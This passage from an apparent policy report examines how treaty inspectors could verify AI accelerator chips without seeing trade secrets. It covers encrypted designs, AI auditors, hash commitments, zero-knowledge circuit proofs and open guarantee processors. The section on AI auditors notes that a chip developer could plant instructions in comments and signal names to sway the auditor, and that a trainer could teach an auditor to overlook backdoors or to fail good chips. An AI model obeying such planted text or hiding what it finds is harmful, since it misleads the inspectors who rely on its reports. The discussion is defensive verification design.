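The chip industry has also tried using design software as the trusted third party. A company that wants to license a circuit block without letting the customer read it can use the IEEE 1735 standard to encrypt the block's hardware description so that only approved design programs can open it. The customer runs one of these programs, which decrypts the block internally, simulates it or turns it into gates, and is supposed to keep the readable text hidden. The company also attaches rules about what the program may show the customer.

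A developer could send inspectors an encrypted design along with a program that answers only agreed questions, so that no human would have to see the design. This looks like a promising model for inspections, but the program has to be able to decrypt the design on a computer the inspectors control. Inspectors who can break into the program can therefore get the design.

The CERT Coordination Center's *IEEE P1735 implementations may have weak cryptographic protections* (2017) warned that the standard's methods were flawed and that in the worst cases an attacker could recover the whole design. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) describes structural weaknesses in the standard that cryptography cannot fix, and reports breaking implementations across the industry.

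The failure came from leaving the trusted program in the hands of the person it was meant to restrict. Treaty parties could avoid this by running the program on a machine that both sides guard, but that machine would be an information barrier and just as difficult to build. Both sides would also still have to trust the company that wrote the program, which in a treaty between the United States and China might well be American. In *BlindMarket*, Liu, Judson and colleagues (2026) object to this reliance on the software vendor and propose a cryptographic way for a buyer and seller to check a hidden design without any third party.

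### AI auditors that forget

The AI agents that Baker and colleagues would consider putting behind an information barrier could also replace human reviewers, and the parties could erase the agents' memory afterwards. The agents could also be much faster than humans. A thousand copies each reading 200 lines an hour would get through the example chip's 5 million lines in 25 hours, although they would need longer to work out how the parts interact.

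In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work, but evidence from software was already encouraging. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched for flaws in widely used programs. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones.

Early tests on hardware also went well, though on a small scale. In TrojanWhisper, a test published in late 2024, the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro detected every hardware Trojan in a set of short hardware descriptions. GPT-4o missed some after the researchers renamed signals and rearranged the code, and both models were worse at locating the malicious lines than at detecting that a Trojan was present. Current models are far more capable, but an accelerator's description is vastly longer than these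 examples, and a state would test its backdoor against the best available models before using it.

Inspectors could test an auditor's skill in a way similar to the AVNG's open mode, by giving it designs in which their own engineers had hidden backdoors and counting how many it found. If it found 95 out of 100, they would know roughly how well it detects tricks their engineers thought of, but not how well it would detect one that none of them had thought of.

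The harder issue is control of the AI auditor, since examining its parameters would not reveal what its trainer had taught it to overlook. The chip's developer could also try to influence the auditor by hiding instructions to it in the comments and signal names of the hardware description. The inspectors could delete the comments and replace the names with random ones, but this would make the description harder for the auditor to follow.

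The auditor does not have to be one that both sides trust, because the two sides have different worries. The inspectors should choose and train it, since they worry that it will miss a backdoor. The developer worries that the auditor will leak the design, so the developer should help guard the computer, limit the answer to a few bits and watch the memory being erased. The inspectors would also want to keep the auditor secret, since a developer with a copy could practise getting backdoors past it. Baker and colleagues point out that the technology that hides the developer's files from the inspectors could also protect the inspectors' model from the developer. The auditor could run in a jointly verified data centre, which Harack and colleagues think states could create within a few years, given a serious effort.

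This division leaves one opening for abuse. The inspecting state could train its auditor to fail a good chip, perhaps to hurt a foreign company, and the developer would have nothing to rebut if the answer were only one word. If the auditor had to identify the circuit it objected to, a few engineers accepted by both sides could examine that circuit and its connections. They would see only a tiny part of the chip and could finish in days, so it would be much easier to find people willing to work in isolation.

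## Cryptographic commitments and proofs about a hidden design

An AI auditor has to run in the same place as the design, so it would need a computer that both sides guard. Cryptography could remove the need for this shared computer. The developer would keep the design on its own machines, the inspectors would run their own software on theirs, and the two sides would exchange messages that reveal only what the developer has agreed to reveal. This would avoid disputes over who last had access to the shared computer, and no reviewer would see the design and remember it.

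The simplest such message is a commitment. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposed using one in talks between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but the list could also help it plan an attack. Under the proposal, North Korean diplomats could arrive with a single number of 256 or 512 bits on a piece of paper. The number would commit North Korea to the whole list, which it would reveal one site at a time as the talks progressed, and the Americans would notice if it changed an entry.

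### Committing to a layout

A developer could commit to the layout of the 800-square-millimetre accelerator in five steps:

1. It cuts the layout into tiles of 0.1 by 0.1 millimetres. This gives 80,000 tiles, each with about a million transistors.
2. It adds a secret random number to each tile's file, using a different number for each tile.
3. It puts each file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into, say, 256 bits. Changing a single shape in the tile gives a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file, or find two files with the same hash.
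4. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one hash remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last hash its root.
5. It gives the inspectors the root, which is 32 bytes long.

With 80,000 tiles, the pairing takes 17 rounds. To open a tile later, the developer hands over the tile's file, its random number and 17 other hashes, one from each round. The inspectors redo the calculation, and if they arrive at the same root, the tile is the one the developer committed to. The other 79,999 tiles stay hidden.

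The random numbers prevent guessing. Each opening shows the inspectors the hash of a neighbouring tile. Without a random number in that hash, they could hash a standard block of memory and see whether it matched.

Philippe and colleagues also nested commitments, so that North Korea could reveal a site's location first and its inventory later. A developer could likewise commit to each layer of a tile separately, then show inspectors the wiring and withhold the transistor layers, which contain the foundry's gate shapes, until inspectors had a reason to look at them.

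Both sides have to trust the hash function. A developer that could find two layouts with the same root could commit to both and show whichever one suited it. For a 256-bit hash, finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, but hash functions can have flaws that make it easier. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an American standard since 1995. A flaw discovered after the commitment is less of a threat, because the developer would have to find a second layout that matches the hash it had already handed over, which is much harder than finding any matching pair.

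Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two hash functions so that the result is secure as long as at least one of them is. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system for tracking warheads that does this with an American function and a Russian one. Perry and Zhukov's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. An agreement between the United States and China could combine an American function with SM3, the Chinese standard.

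### What a sample of tiles would catch

Suppose the developer commits to a clean layout but sends the factory a different one. The inspectors delayer a chip, ask the developer to open 800 random tiles, and compare each with the same spot on the chip. They see 1% of the layout. Even if they never make a mistake in the comparison, their chance of success depends on how many tiles differ:

| Tiles that differ | Chance that the 800 opened tiles include at least one |
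|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 400, the area of the security block | 98% |
| 800 | More than 99.9% |

Random openings would therefore expose a factory that had left out the whole security block, but would probably miss a backdoor. The thousand-transistor circuit described earlier takes up a thousandth of one tile. The inspectors' chance of finding it equals the share of the layout they see, as with random access under managed access, so smaller tiles would not help. The commitment adds a guarantee that the developer cannot change a tile after learning which ones the inspectors want to see.

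Opening 1% of the tiles can also reveal far more than 1% of the secrets. Suppose the accelerator contains 144 identical arithmetic units. Any given spot in the unit then appears in 144 different tiles, and there is only a 24% chance that the inspectors open none of them. Because the units are identical, a competitor could combine the opened tiles to recover about three quarters of the unit's layout.

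The developer could exploit this repetition by lining up the tiles the same way on every unit, using the same random number for matching tiles, and giving the inspectors all 80,000 hashes. Matching tiles would then have matching hashes, so a backdoor in just one of the 144 declared units would cause a visible mismatch without anyone opening a tile. The inspectors would learn where the units are, but a die photograph shows that anyway. A backdoor in all 144 units would still go undetected.

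Neither side alone should choose the tiles for a random check. A developer that could predict the choice would put any backdoor in other tiles, and inspectors from a rival state might pick the tiles most worth copying. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes a possible solution for missile silos, in which a state would make a cryptographically protected declaration and a public random-number generator would select the silos it had to show were empty.

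Inspectors could still ask for particular tiles. They would always want to see all 400 tiles of the security block, and after a tip about another part of the chip, they could ask for its tiles too. The North Korean proposal includes a similar procedure. Its tree has a place for each of 151,200 points on a map of the country, although Philippe and colleagues expected only 100 to 200 sites. The United States could name the coordinates of a suspicious building, and North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there without revealing its other sites.

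### Testing a circuit without seeing it

Opening a tile reveals everything in it. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove a fact about tiles that stay closed. Cryptographers introduced these proofs in 1985, and researchers later applied them to the sale of circuit blocks. A buyer wants to know that a block works before paying for it, but the seller doesn't want to show the block until it has been paid.

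The early systems simulated a chip design without revealing it. In *Pythia* (Mouris and Tsoutsos, 2020), the buyer chooses test inputs, and the seller runs its secret netlist on them and proves that the outputs came from an honest simulation. A short digest of the netlist shows that the seller used the same circuit every time. Mouris and Tsoutsos tested the system on standard benchmark circuits with at most a few thousand wires. Even on a server with 748 gigabytes of memory, they had to cut the circuits into nine-gate pieces to process 96 at once.

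*Garbled EDA* (Hashemi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) aims to protect the secrets of circuit designers, software vendors and foundries during a simulation. This would suit an accelerator whose secrets belong to several companies, although Liu and colleagues point out that it relies on a trusted software vendor. *MPℓ◦C* (Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos, 2023) keeps the buyer's test inputs secret as well as the design, so the two sides learn only whether the circuit passed. It ran more than a hundred times faster than earlier methods that compute on encrypted data.

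Like ordinary testing, all of these systems would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a 128-bit trigger. In *zk-Sherlock*, Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos tried to get around this by measuring how often each hidden signal switches, since the trigger of a hardware Trojan rarely does. That is a useful clue, but the signals in a rarely used error handler also seldom switch, and the inspectors would need to see the circuit to tell the two apart.

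### Proving that two circuits never differ

*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. The method, ZK-CEC, starts with a public specification, which can be a table of correct outputs or a simple circuit that produces them. The developer's circuit stays secret. It should give the same outputs but may be smaller or faster because of tricks the developer wants to protect.

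The developer joins the two circuits into one. Both halves receive the same inputs, and extra gates compare their outputs. The combined circuit outputs 1 if any of these outputs differ and 0 if they all match. If it can never output 1, the secret circuit does exactly what the specification requires for every input.

To prove this, the developer describes the combined circuit as a long list of conditions, such as "wire 5 is on or wire 9 is off", and adds the condition that the final output is 1. If the two halves always agree, the conditions contradict one another, and software can find the contradiction in small steps. For example, it can conclude "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". The proof is complete when the software derives both a statement and its opposite.

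The developer commits to each condition and each step of this proof. It encodes the conditions as polynomials, and the inspectors check the steps by having the developer evaluate the hidden polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials almost never have the same value at a random point, so a false step would almost certainly fail the check.

Keeping some of the conditions secret gives the developer a way to cheat. It could put both "A" and "not A" in the secret part and derive a contradiction that has nothing to do with the specification. ZK-CEC therefore makes four checks:

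- The public conditions correctly describe the specification and the comparison.
- All the conditions together lead to a contradiction.
- The secret conditions do not contradict one another, because at least one set of wire values satisfies them all.
- The secret circuit shares only its inputs and outputs with the specification.

These checks seem to leave a gap that would matter more in an inspection than in a sale. The third check shows that the secret conditions allow at least one input, but not that they allow every input. A developer could add a secret condition that the input never equals the backdoor's trigger. The conditions would still be consistent, and the proof would succeed even if the real circuit misbehaved on that input. A buyer would find the extra condition when the seller opened the design after payment. Treaty inspectors would never see the design, so the developer would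 also have to prove that its secret conditions describe only ordinary gates.

Shen and colleagues tested ZK-CEC on 37 small circuits, with 80 gigabytes of memory for each side. They also tried a faster version that combines some steps of the proof. These are some of the times:

| Circuit | Possible inputs | Standard version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-bit adder | About 1 million | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
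| 4-bit multiplier | 256 | 53 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5-bit multiplier | 1,024 | 424 seconds | 160 seconds |
| 6-bit multiplier | 4,096 | 4,125 seconds | 1,455 seconds |
| AES S-box, a substitution table used in encryption | 256 | 4,951 seconds | 1,763 seconds |

Each additional bit made the multiplier proof eight to ten times slower. At that rate, a 16-bit multiplier would take hundreds of thousands of years. Most of the difficulty comes from the length of the underlying proof rather than from secrecy. The proof grows from about 16,000 steps for the 4-bit multiplier to 667,000 for the 6-bit one. Keeping the design secret made the work about 2,500 times slower in the two cases Shen and colleagues measured. Attempts on larger circuits ran out of memory or time.

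The circuits in the table also have so few possible inputs that ordinary testing could try them all and be just as conclusive. For the S-box, 256 hidden tests would be enough. ZK-CEC would be more useful for a circuit with too many possible inputs to test, such as one that compares two 128-bit licence numbers. The results for comparison circuits are more encouraging than those for multipliers. The proof for a circuit that compares two 10-bit numbers took 14 seconds, about twice as long as for one that compares two 6-bit numbers.

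The standard version reveals the number of steps in the proof, the number of conditions, the length of the longest condition, and roughly how many gates the secret circuit has. A seller may be happy to show that its circuit is small. The faster version also reveals how many steps the developer combined in each group. Shen and colleagues calculate that even for a 4-bit adder, this leaves at least 10¹³⁶ possible structures for the proof. A rival could not try them all, but it might know where to start from how engineers usually build adders.

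ZK-CEC works only for circuits whose outputs depend solely on their current inputs. The example chip's security block is not such a circuit, because it has to store a count of operations. For circuits with memory, Shen and colleagues suggest separately checking the logic between one set of memory cells and the next.

### Hiding the inspectors' question too

With ZK-CEC, the developer knows exactly what the inspectors are checking. BlindMarket, a system by Liu and colleagues, hides this from the developer and also hides the design from the inspectors. The inspectors would need only a rule that the circuit must obey, not a complete specification.

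The developer turns its design into a list of conditions, and the inspectors write another list that describes a violation of the rule, such as "the licence has expired and the arithmetic units are still running". Their computers then search together for a set of wire values that satisfies both lists, using scrambled data that reveal nothing to either side about the other's list. The circuit can break the rule if a solution is found, and if none exists, it obeys the rule for the number of clock ticks the two sides agreed to examine.

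Liu and colleagues ran 13 benchmarks, including a traffic-light controller, a serial transmitter and a memory controller. Their checks covered between one and seven clock ticks. On a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz, seven ticks last about five nanoseconds. A seven-tick check would miss a 128-bit trigger that arrived one byte at a time, because the trigger would take 16 ticks.

BlindMarket completed 12 of the 13 benchmarks on the full designs. The fastest took about a minute and a half, and the slowest, the memory controller, took about 37 days. The same search takes 38 seconds without secrecy, so the cryptography made it about 84,000 times slower.

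Pruning greatly reduced the time needed for some designs. The developer starts at the signal the inspectors are asking about, traces back to every gate that can influence it, and leaves out the rest. For the memory controller, this cut the number of variables from 5,183 to 268 and the time to 294 seconds. The benchmark that had previously not finished, a circuit that directs traffic between parts of a chip, took eight minutes.

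But pruning helps little when most of the circuit can influence the signal. The benchmark most like a security block is a password-protected controller for a chip's test port. Liu and colleagues checked whether any invalid input could get past the password. The search took 4.1 days on the full design and 4.0 days after pruning.

Pruning also tells the developer which signal the inspectors are interested in, but not what they want to know about it. Liu and colleagues suggest hiding the real request among decoys. Treaty inspectors would hardly need to do this, since everyone knows they care about the stop signal. To speed up the search further, the developer supplies hints about which signals to try first. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Poster*, an early account of BlindMarket, that these hints reveal the number of control-signal bits in the design.

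A more serious problem for a treaty is that the developer does the pruning. A dishonest developer could remove the backdoor along with the irrelevant gates, or submit a different design. BlindMarket assumes that both sides follow the protocol, even if they try to learn more than they should, and does not protect against false inputs. That assumption may be reasonable for a company that wants repeat customers, but treaty inspectors are there because the developer might cheat.

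Other methods can force both sides to follow the protocol, but they usually require more computation. Mouris and colleagues include one in MPℓ◦C. Even then, the inspectors would know only that the computers had correctly examined the file the developer supplied. The protocol would also have to check that file against an earlier commitment and prove that any pruning had removed only gates that could not affect the signal.

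### From small circuits to an accelerator

The AES S-box circuit that Shen and colleagues tested has about 200 gates. At four transistors per gate, the example chip has about 20 billion. If engineers could divide a large circuit into modules no harder to check than the S-box, the standard version of ZK-CEC would take this long on one computer:

| Circuit | Approximate number of gates | Time |
|---|---|---|
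| AES S-box | 200 | 83 minutes |
| One of Petrie's licence-checking blocks | 10,000 | 3 days |
| The 4-square-millimetre security block | 100 million | 78 years |
| The whole accelerator | 20 billion | 16,000 years |

A thousand computers could finish the proof for the security block in about a month and the proof for the accelerator in 16 years. The most promising case for cryptographic proof would be a security block made of 10,000 identical copies of Petrie's block, because the developer could prove one copy correct in three days and then show that the others are the same.

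These times are optimistic in one respect, because many modules would be harder than an S-box. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more ambitious feature, a processor that can recheck some of the chip's work. It would need about half a percent (1/192) of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which is also the security block's share of the example chip. It would also need public-key cryptography to confirm that updates are authentic. The most common kinds multiply numbers hundreds of bits long, and multiplication slowed ZK-CEC down the most.

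However, ZK-CEC is an early system. Engineers already use algebra to check multipliers far larger than 6 bits when they don't need to hide the circuit, and a zero-knowledge version of those methods might avoid much of the slowdown.

Proofs about the rest of the accelerator face difficulties besides speed. ZK-CEC can hide how a circuit works, but it needs a public specification of what the circuit does. That is fine for a multiplier, whose function everyone knows, but the specification of the circuits that schedule the accelerator's work may itself be secret. A BlindMarket check would need only a rule, such as that nothing in the chip can keep the arithmetic units running after the stop signal. But a large part of the chip can influence whether those units run, so pruning might leave out very little.

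### From the file to the silicon

ZK-CEC's proof covers only a list of conditions, so inspectors would still have to confirm that those conditions correspond to the committed netlist, the netlist to the layout, and the layout to the chip. The developer could in principle prove that its files match one another without revealing them, but matching the netlist to the layout would require recognising billions of shapes as gates and wires inside a zero-knowledge proof, which nobody appears to have done. Only a physical examination can show that a chip matches the layout.

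Perry and Zhukov face the same problem with warheads. Their system can prove that each recorded movement of a warhead follows the treaty's rules without revealing where the warhead went, but the records come from each country's own inventory database. They argue that these databases are likely to be accurate because a country that kept false records might lose track of its own weapons, and foreign intelligence agencies might notice the discrepancies. A chip developer would run less risk if it sent the real layout to the factory and committed to a copy with a thousand transistors removed, because the false copy would not disrupt its daily work.

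## An open verification feature inside a closed chip

Hiding the circuit made Shen and colleagues' proofs about 2,500 times slower. The developer could avoid that slowdown for the example chip's security block by publishing the block's design. Engineers in any country could then study it for as long as they liked, run ordinary proof software on it and discuss what they found. The developer would give up little, because counting operations and checking licences does not make an accelerator faster than its competitors. If every developer used the same block, engineers would need to analyse it only once. Each chip would still hold secret keys, but engineers could check the circuit without them.

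Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose flexHEG, a system built on this idea. They write that a trusted third party would ideally carry out inspections, but they think the major powers would find it extremely difficult to agree on one. They would instead attach a device to AI chips to do the third party's job, and make the device's design fully open so that every state could search it for backdoors.

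### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The device would have a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose processor that checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure, a sealed housing that detects tampering, would surround both the guarantee processor and the accelerator. In the most robust version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through an interlock.

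The guarantee processor reads the passing data, works out what the accelerator is computing and signs a statement about it. The statement might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. The processor also encrypts outgoing data and controls which other accelerators get the keys to read it. By withholding keys, it could stop a company from linking more accelerators than the agreement allows.

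If someone cuts into the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the device's keys, and it can no longer sign anything. The parties could also have the device burn out tiny fuses in the accelerator, which would ruin the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set them off remotely. The processor could also block the accelerator unless it received a firmware update every three months, for example. If several states had to approve each update, the developer would no longer control the firmware alone.

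According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the developer could publish the guarantee processor's design without revealing trade secrets because it can be smaller, simpler and less performance-sensitive than the accelerator. Much of what a chip developer keeps secret is how it makes its chips so fast, and a processor that doesn't need top speed can use well-known methods. The interlock also lets inspectors treat the accelerator as a black box. They need to know what goes in and out, but much less about how its arithmetic units are arranged.

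The enclosure's design is harder to make public. In April 2025, only four devices on the market, made by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating for physical security under the FIPS 140 standard, and neither company had published much about how its protection works. Such secrecy is common because a drawing of the sensors shows an attacker where to drill. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) respond to a similar worry about publishing the rules for overseeing factories by arguing that the main attackers would be the member states, which would know the rules anyway. The same is true of an enclosure that the states have to approve. But it would then have to withstand attackers who had the plans, and Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

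### On the die, in the package or outside it

An open feature can still depend heavily on the closed chip around it. Baker and colleagues note that when the same chip both runs and verifies AI work, tightening its security may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, which the developer has commercial reasons to resist. Separate verification hardware avoids this conflict. It also changes which secrets inspectors need:

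| Placement | What the feature can observe | What inspectors would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A block on the accelerator die | Signals inside the chip, including operation counts | The layout of the block and the circuits it connects to, the foundry's gate shapes for its newest process, and evidence that nothing else on the die can bypass the block |
| A separate chip in the same package | Traffic between the accelerator and its memory | The wiring of the package, a list of every connection to the accelerator die, and the format of the memory traffic |
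| A device outside the package, such as a network card | Traffic between the accelerator and the rest of the data centre | The wiring of the circuit board, a list of the accelerator's other ports, and the format of its commands and data |

A verification block on the die is the hardest kind for the chip's owner to tamper with. The factory prints it with the same masks as the accelerator, so nobody can divert accelerators before the feature goes in. But inspectors can check the manufactured block only by taking accelerators apart, and publishing the hardware description doesn't release the foundry's secrets. Developers would also have to cooperate. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

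With a separate verification chip in the package, inspectors could collect samples at the factory that makes those chips, without handling an accelerator. A different company could design the verification chips and a different foundry could make them. The accelerator's layout could stay almost entirely secret, provided inspectors could confirm that the accelerator had no other way to communicate. For example, a connection that the developer described as a power supply might also carry data, but inspectors could test for that electrically without seeing the circuits behind the connection.

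Developers would have to disclose the least if the feature were outside the package. Data centre owners can already swap some network cards without the accelerator developer's help, as Amazon does in servers built around Nvidia chips. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place for an interlock. They also discuss plugging a guarantee processor into a spare expansion slot, from which it could read the accelerator's memory. However, the data would pass through several other components first, and a skilled attacker might falsify it.

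The further the feature is from the arithmetic units, the less it can measure directly. The example chip's security block gets its operation counts straight from those circuits. A network card can monitor only the traffic between accelerators, so it would have to estimate the counts from that traffic or recheck parts of a computation the owner declares. A job that fits on a few accelerators in one server might produce almost no network traffic.

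A feature further out also has less data to handle. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, but its route to the wider network carries only 128 gigabytes a second. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the H100's, while encrypting the traffic on the network route would take about 0.5%.

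### OpenTitan and Caliptra

The chip industry already makes open security hardware, including OpenTitan and Caliptra. Both are roots of trust, circuits that check that a device's firmware is genuine when it starts. Neither counts operations or enforces a treaty, but a guarantee processor would need many of the same parts. Petrie and colleagues name both as possible starting points.

OpenTitan is a complete chip that Google and its partners spent seven years developing, with support from the British nonprofit lowRISC. Its manufacturer, Nuvoton, began production in February 2025, according to OpenTitan. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale and that Google expected to install it in its data centres later that year. Although the project runs more than 40,000 tests on the design every night, Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent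 evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that testing the actual chips led to several improvements in their security. *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (lowRISC, August 2026) announced a smaller version, Peppermint, for building into other chips. It is meant for wearables and other small connected devices.

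Caliptra is closer to what a treaty would need, because developers build it into data-centre chips, including AI accelerators. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. It publishes its specification, hardware description and firmware, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project. AMD and Nvidia, which compete fiercely in AI chips, have therefore agreed to develop a security block in public. This is the best available evidence that developers don't regard such a block as a trade secret.

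Caliptra is also small. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) gives a total of 1,640,145 gates, with cryptography taking up about 62% of the area. At four transistors per gate, plus about 29 million transistors for its 585 kilobytes of memory, Caliptra would have about 35 million transistors, less than a tenth as many as the example chip's security block and about one part in 2,300 of the whole accelerator. CHIPS Alliance keeps the specification minimal partly because a narrow design is easier to make open.

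Caliptra's adoption is harder to measure. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, reports broad adoption but names no products. SemiAnalysis talked to engineers at the launch and wrote in *Caliptra* that it expected Microsoft and Google to require the technology in the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy. Work on Caliptra was continuing in 2026. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed October conference talks by engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia about Caliptra and a related project.

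China might object that the four founding companies, all American, decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. The wider membership is more mixed. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* lists Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, and Shanghai-based VeriSilicon among the core members. Anyone may also copy and change the design without asking the founders.

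Some parts of both designs stay closed. Caliptra's memory, fuses and noise source sit in a wrapper around the open core, and the company that builds the chip must supply them. The block makes its keys from random numbers produced by the noise source, so if that source were secretly predictable, someone could guess the keys even if the published design were sound. OpenTitan's public files contain stand-ins for some analogue parts, which the manufacturer replaces with its own designs. The standard gates, the memory cells and the final layout also depend on the foundry's confidential data. To compare a finished chip with its layout, inspectors would still need an agreement with the foundry, although it would cover a much smaller piece of silicon.

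### Three routes to a shared design

States could adopt an existing design, create a new one together or combine rival designs. Aarne and Petrie discuss all three and think different parts of the device may need different approaches.

Adopting an existing design may be the cheapest and fastest option, but commercial security blocks are often so tightly integrated with their makers' other products that other developers could not easily copy them. Companies also design them to resist weaker attackers than a hostile government, and rush to release them before their competitors do. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid many of these problems, but they usually have limited resources.

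Even an open design might contain a backdoor that reviewers miss, or one that they suspect but cannot prove, as with the Dual_EC_DRBG standard. Aarne and Petrie suggest an international review in which the designers have to justify every choice. Without such explanations, even an honest design can look suspicious. When DES became an American encryption standard in 1977, its designers didn't say how they had chosen some of its tables, and many people suspected a backdoor. Years later it emerged that the tables protected against an attack that was not public when DES was designed.

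If the review did not satisfy a suspicious state, the parties could design the device together from scratch. Each side could object to the other's proposals as they were made, and they would settle on options that neither distrusted. Aarne and Petrie think this is especially valuable for the enclosure, because engineers can prove properties of a circuit's logic but can't prove that a box will resist every drill and probe.

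The main drawback is development time. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that an open research programme could in three years bring the guarantee processor, enclosure and interlock close enough to completion for industry to take over. It puts the cost at about $30 million, the price of a thousand H100s at $30,000 each. But IFP assumes a single focused team or a programme like DARPA's, and rival governments that had to agree on every component would probably need longer. If the United States developed the device alone, China would again have to review an existing American design.

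States that can't work together could each make their own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the American processor would not help the United States unless the Chinese processor gave the same wrong answer. Other countries could trust the pair as long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding. Each bloc might keep its own processor's design secret, since its rival would rely on a different one.

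Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, an increase of $1,500 for a $30,000 accelerator. The two sides would also have to make the outputs match exactly. If each processor generated its own random encryption key, their encrypted outputs would never match. Each key would have to combine two random numbers, one from each processor, and each processor would have to commit to its number before receiving the other's.

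Reliability could be a bigger worry than cost. A bloc could shut down its rival's accelerators during a crisis by making its own processor give an output that doesn't match the other's. Petrie and Aarne also consider using three processors and a majority vote. One faulty processor then couldn't stop the accelerator, but the maker of the third processor would decide the result whenever the American and Chinese processors' outputs differed.

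Both blocs would also have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs and the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, so that an attacker would have to get through both. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs build each other's guarantee processors, because a bloc could add a flaw that lets it restrict its rival's chips.

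### Huang's objection

Whatever design the states arrive at, they still have to find out whether the factory made it. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American hardware engineer who helped build an open-source laptop, thinks openness doesn't help them check. In bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, he concludes that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", meaning there is no inherent reason to trust either.

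Experts can review a software program once and publish its hash. Anyone else can then hash their own copy immediately before running it to confirm that it is the version the experts approved. Huang argues that chips have no equivalent. He has edited chip masks after a design was supposedly final and has seen suppliers replace parts without telling anyone. Warehouse workers or customs officials could also swap a good chip for a bad one. Delayering destroys the chip, so a chip checked this way can't be used afterward.

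The objection is strong, but Huang's conclusion goes too far for a treaty. Publishing a design makes it much easier to search for backdoors, though it can't show that the factory followed the design. A closed chip leaves open both whether the design has backdoors and whether the factory followed it. Huang is also writing for people who must trust the one device they own, whereas treaty inspectors can destroy a random sample of a large batch. But for device owners and inspectors alike, Huang is right that checking one component achieves little if something else in the system can get around it.

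A separate open chip would also make the factory easier to monitor. Aarne and Petrie propose locking some of the manufacturing equipment to the approved design, stationing representatives of each bloc on site, and randomly assigning finished processors to testing laboratories. An accelerator developer could hardly allow foreign observers and cameras around its own production line, but a line that made only guarantee processors would reveal none of the accelerator's secrets.

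Huang's own remedy is simpler hardware. For a secure messaging device called Betrusted, Huang's team chose a black-and-white display whose transistors are large enough to see with a cheap USB microscope and too few to hide a useful backdoor. A guarantee processor could not be that simple, but as a separate chip it could be made on an older process with larger features. In 2020 Google and the American foundry SkyWater published the design kit for a 130-nanometre process, so a chip made on that process could have an open layout too.

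At 130 nanometres, a circuit the size of Caliptra might take up 30 square millimetres. Imaging one layer at 50 nanometres per pixel would take 12 billion pixels, compared with 32 trillion for a layer of the accelerator. The 6502 processor could read one layer of this chip in about a day and a half, rather than the ten years it would need for a layer of the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest using an FPGA, a chip of identical logic cells that its owner can wire up after manufacture. Huang chose one for Betrusted. The owner can place the circuit differently each time, so a manufacturer planting a backdoor would not know which cells to alter. Altering enough cells to be sure would make the chip noticeably larger, which an X-ray would show. However, the FPGA itself is a closed design, and Huang's came from the American company Xilinx.

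Older chips are also slow. If a 130-nanometre chip ran at 200 megahertz, an interlock would have to take in about 5,000 bits per clock cycle on the H100's network route and 120,000 on its memory route. Such a chip could count operations or check licences, but it could not recheck much of the accelerator's arithmetic. A newer process would help, but its features would be smaller. *Baochip-1x* (Posch, 2026) describes a mostly open chip for high-security uses made at 22 nanometres. The designers could also keep the decision logic on a slow chip and add a fast one that only moves and encrypts data, but inspectors would then have to examine the fast chip as well.

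## How much of the chip must be examined

Publishing the design of the example chip's security block reveals 4 of the chip's 800 square millimetres. If inspectors need to examine only that block, the developer keeps nearly all its secrets under any of the five methods. The choice of method matters a great deal if someone or something must also examine the other 796 square millimetres.

### The case for examining only the feature

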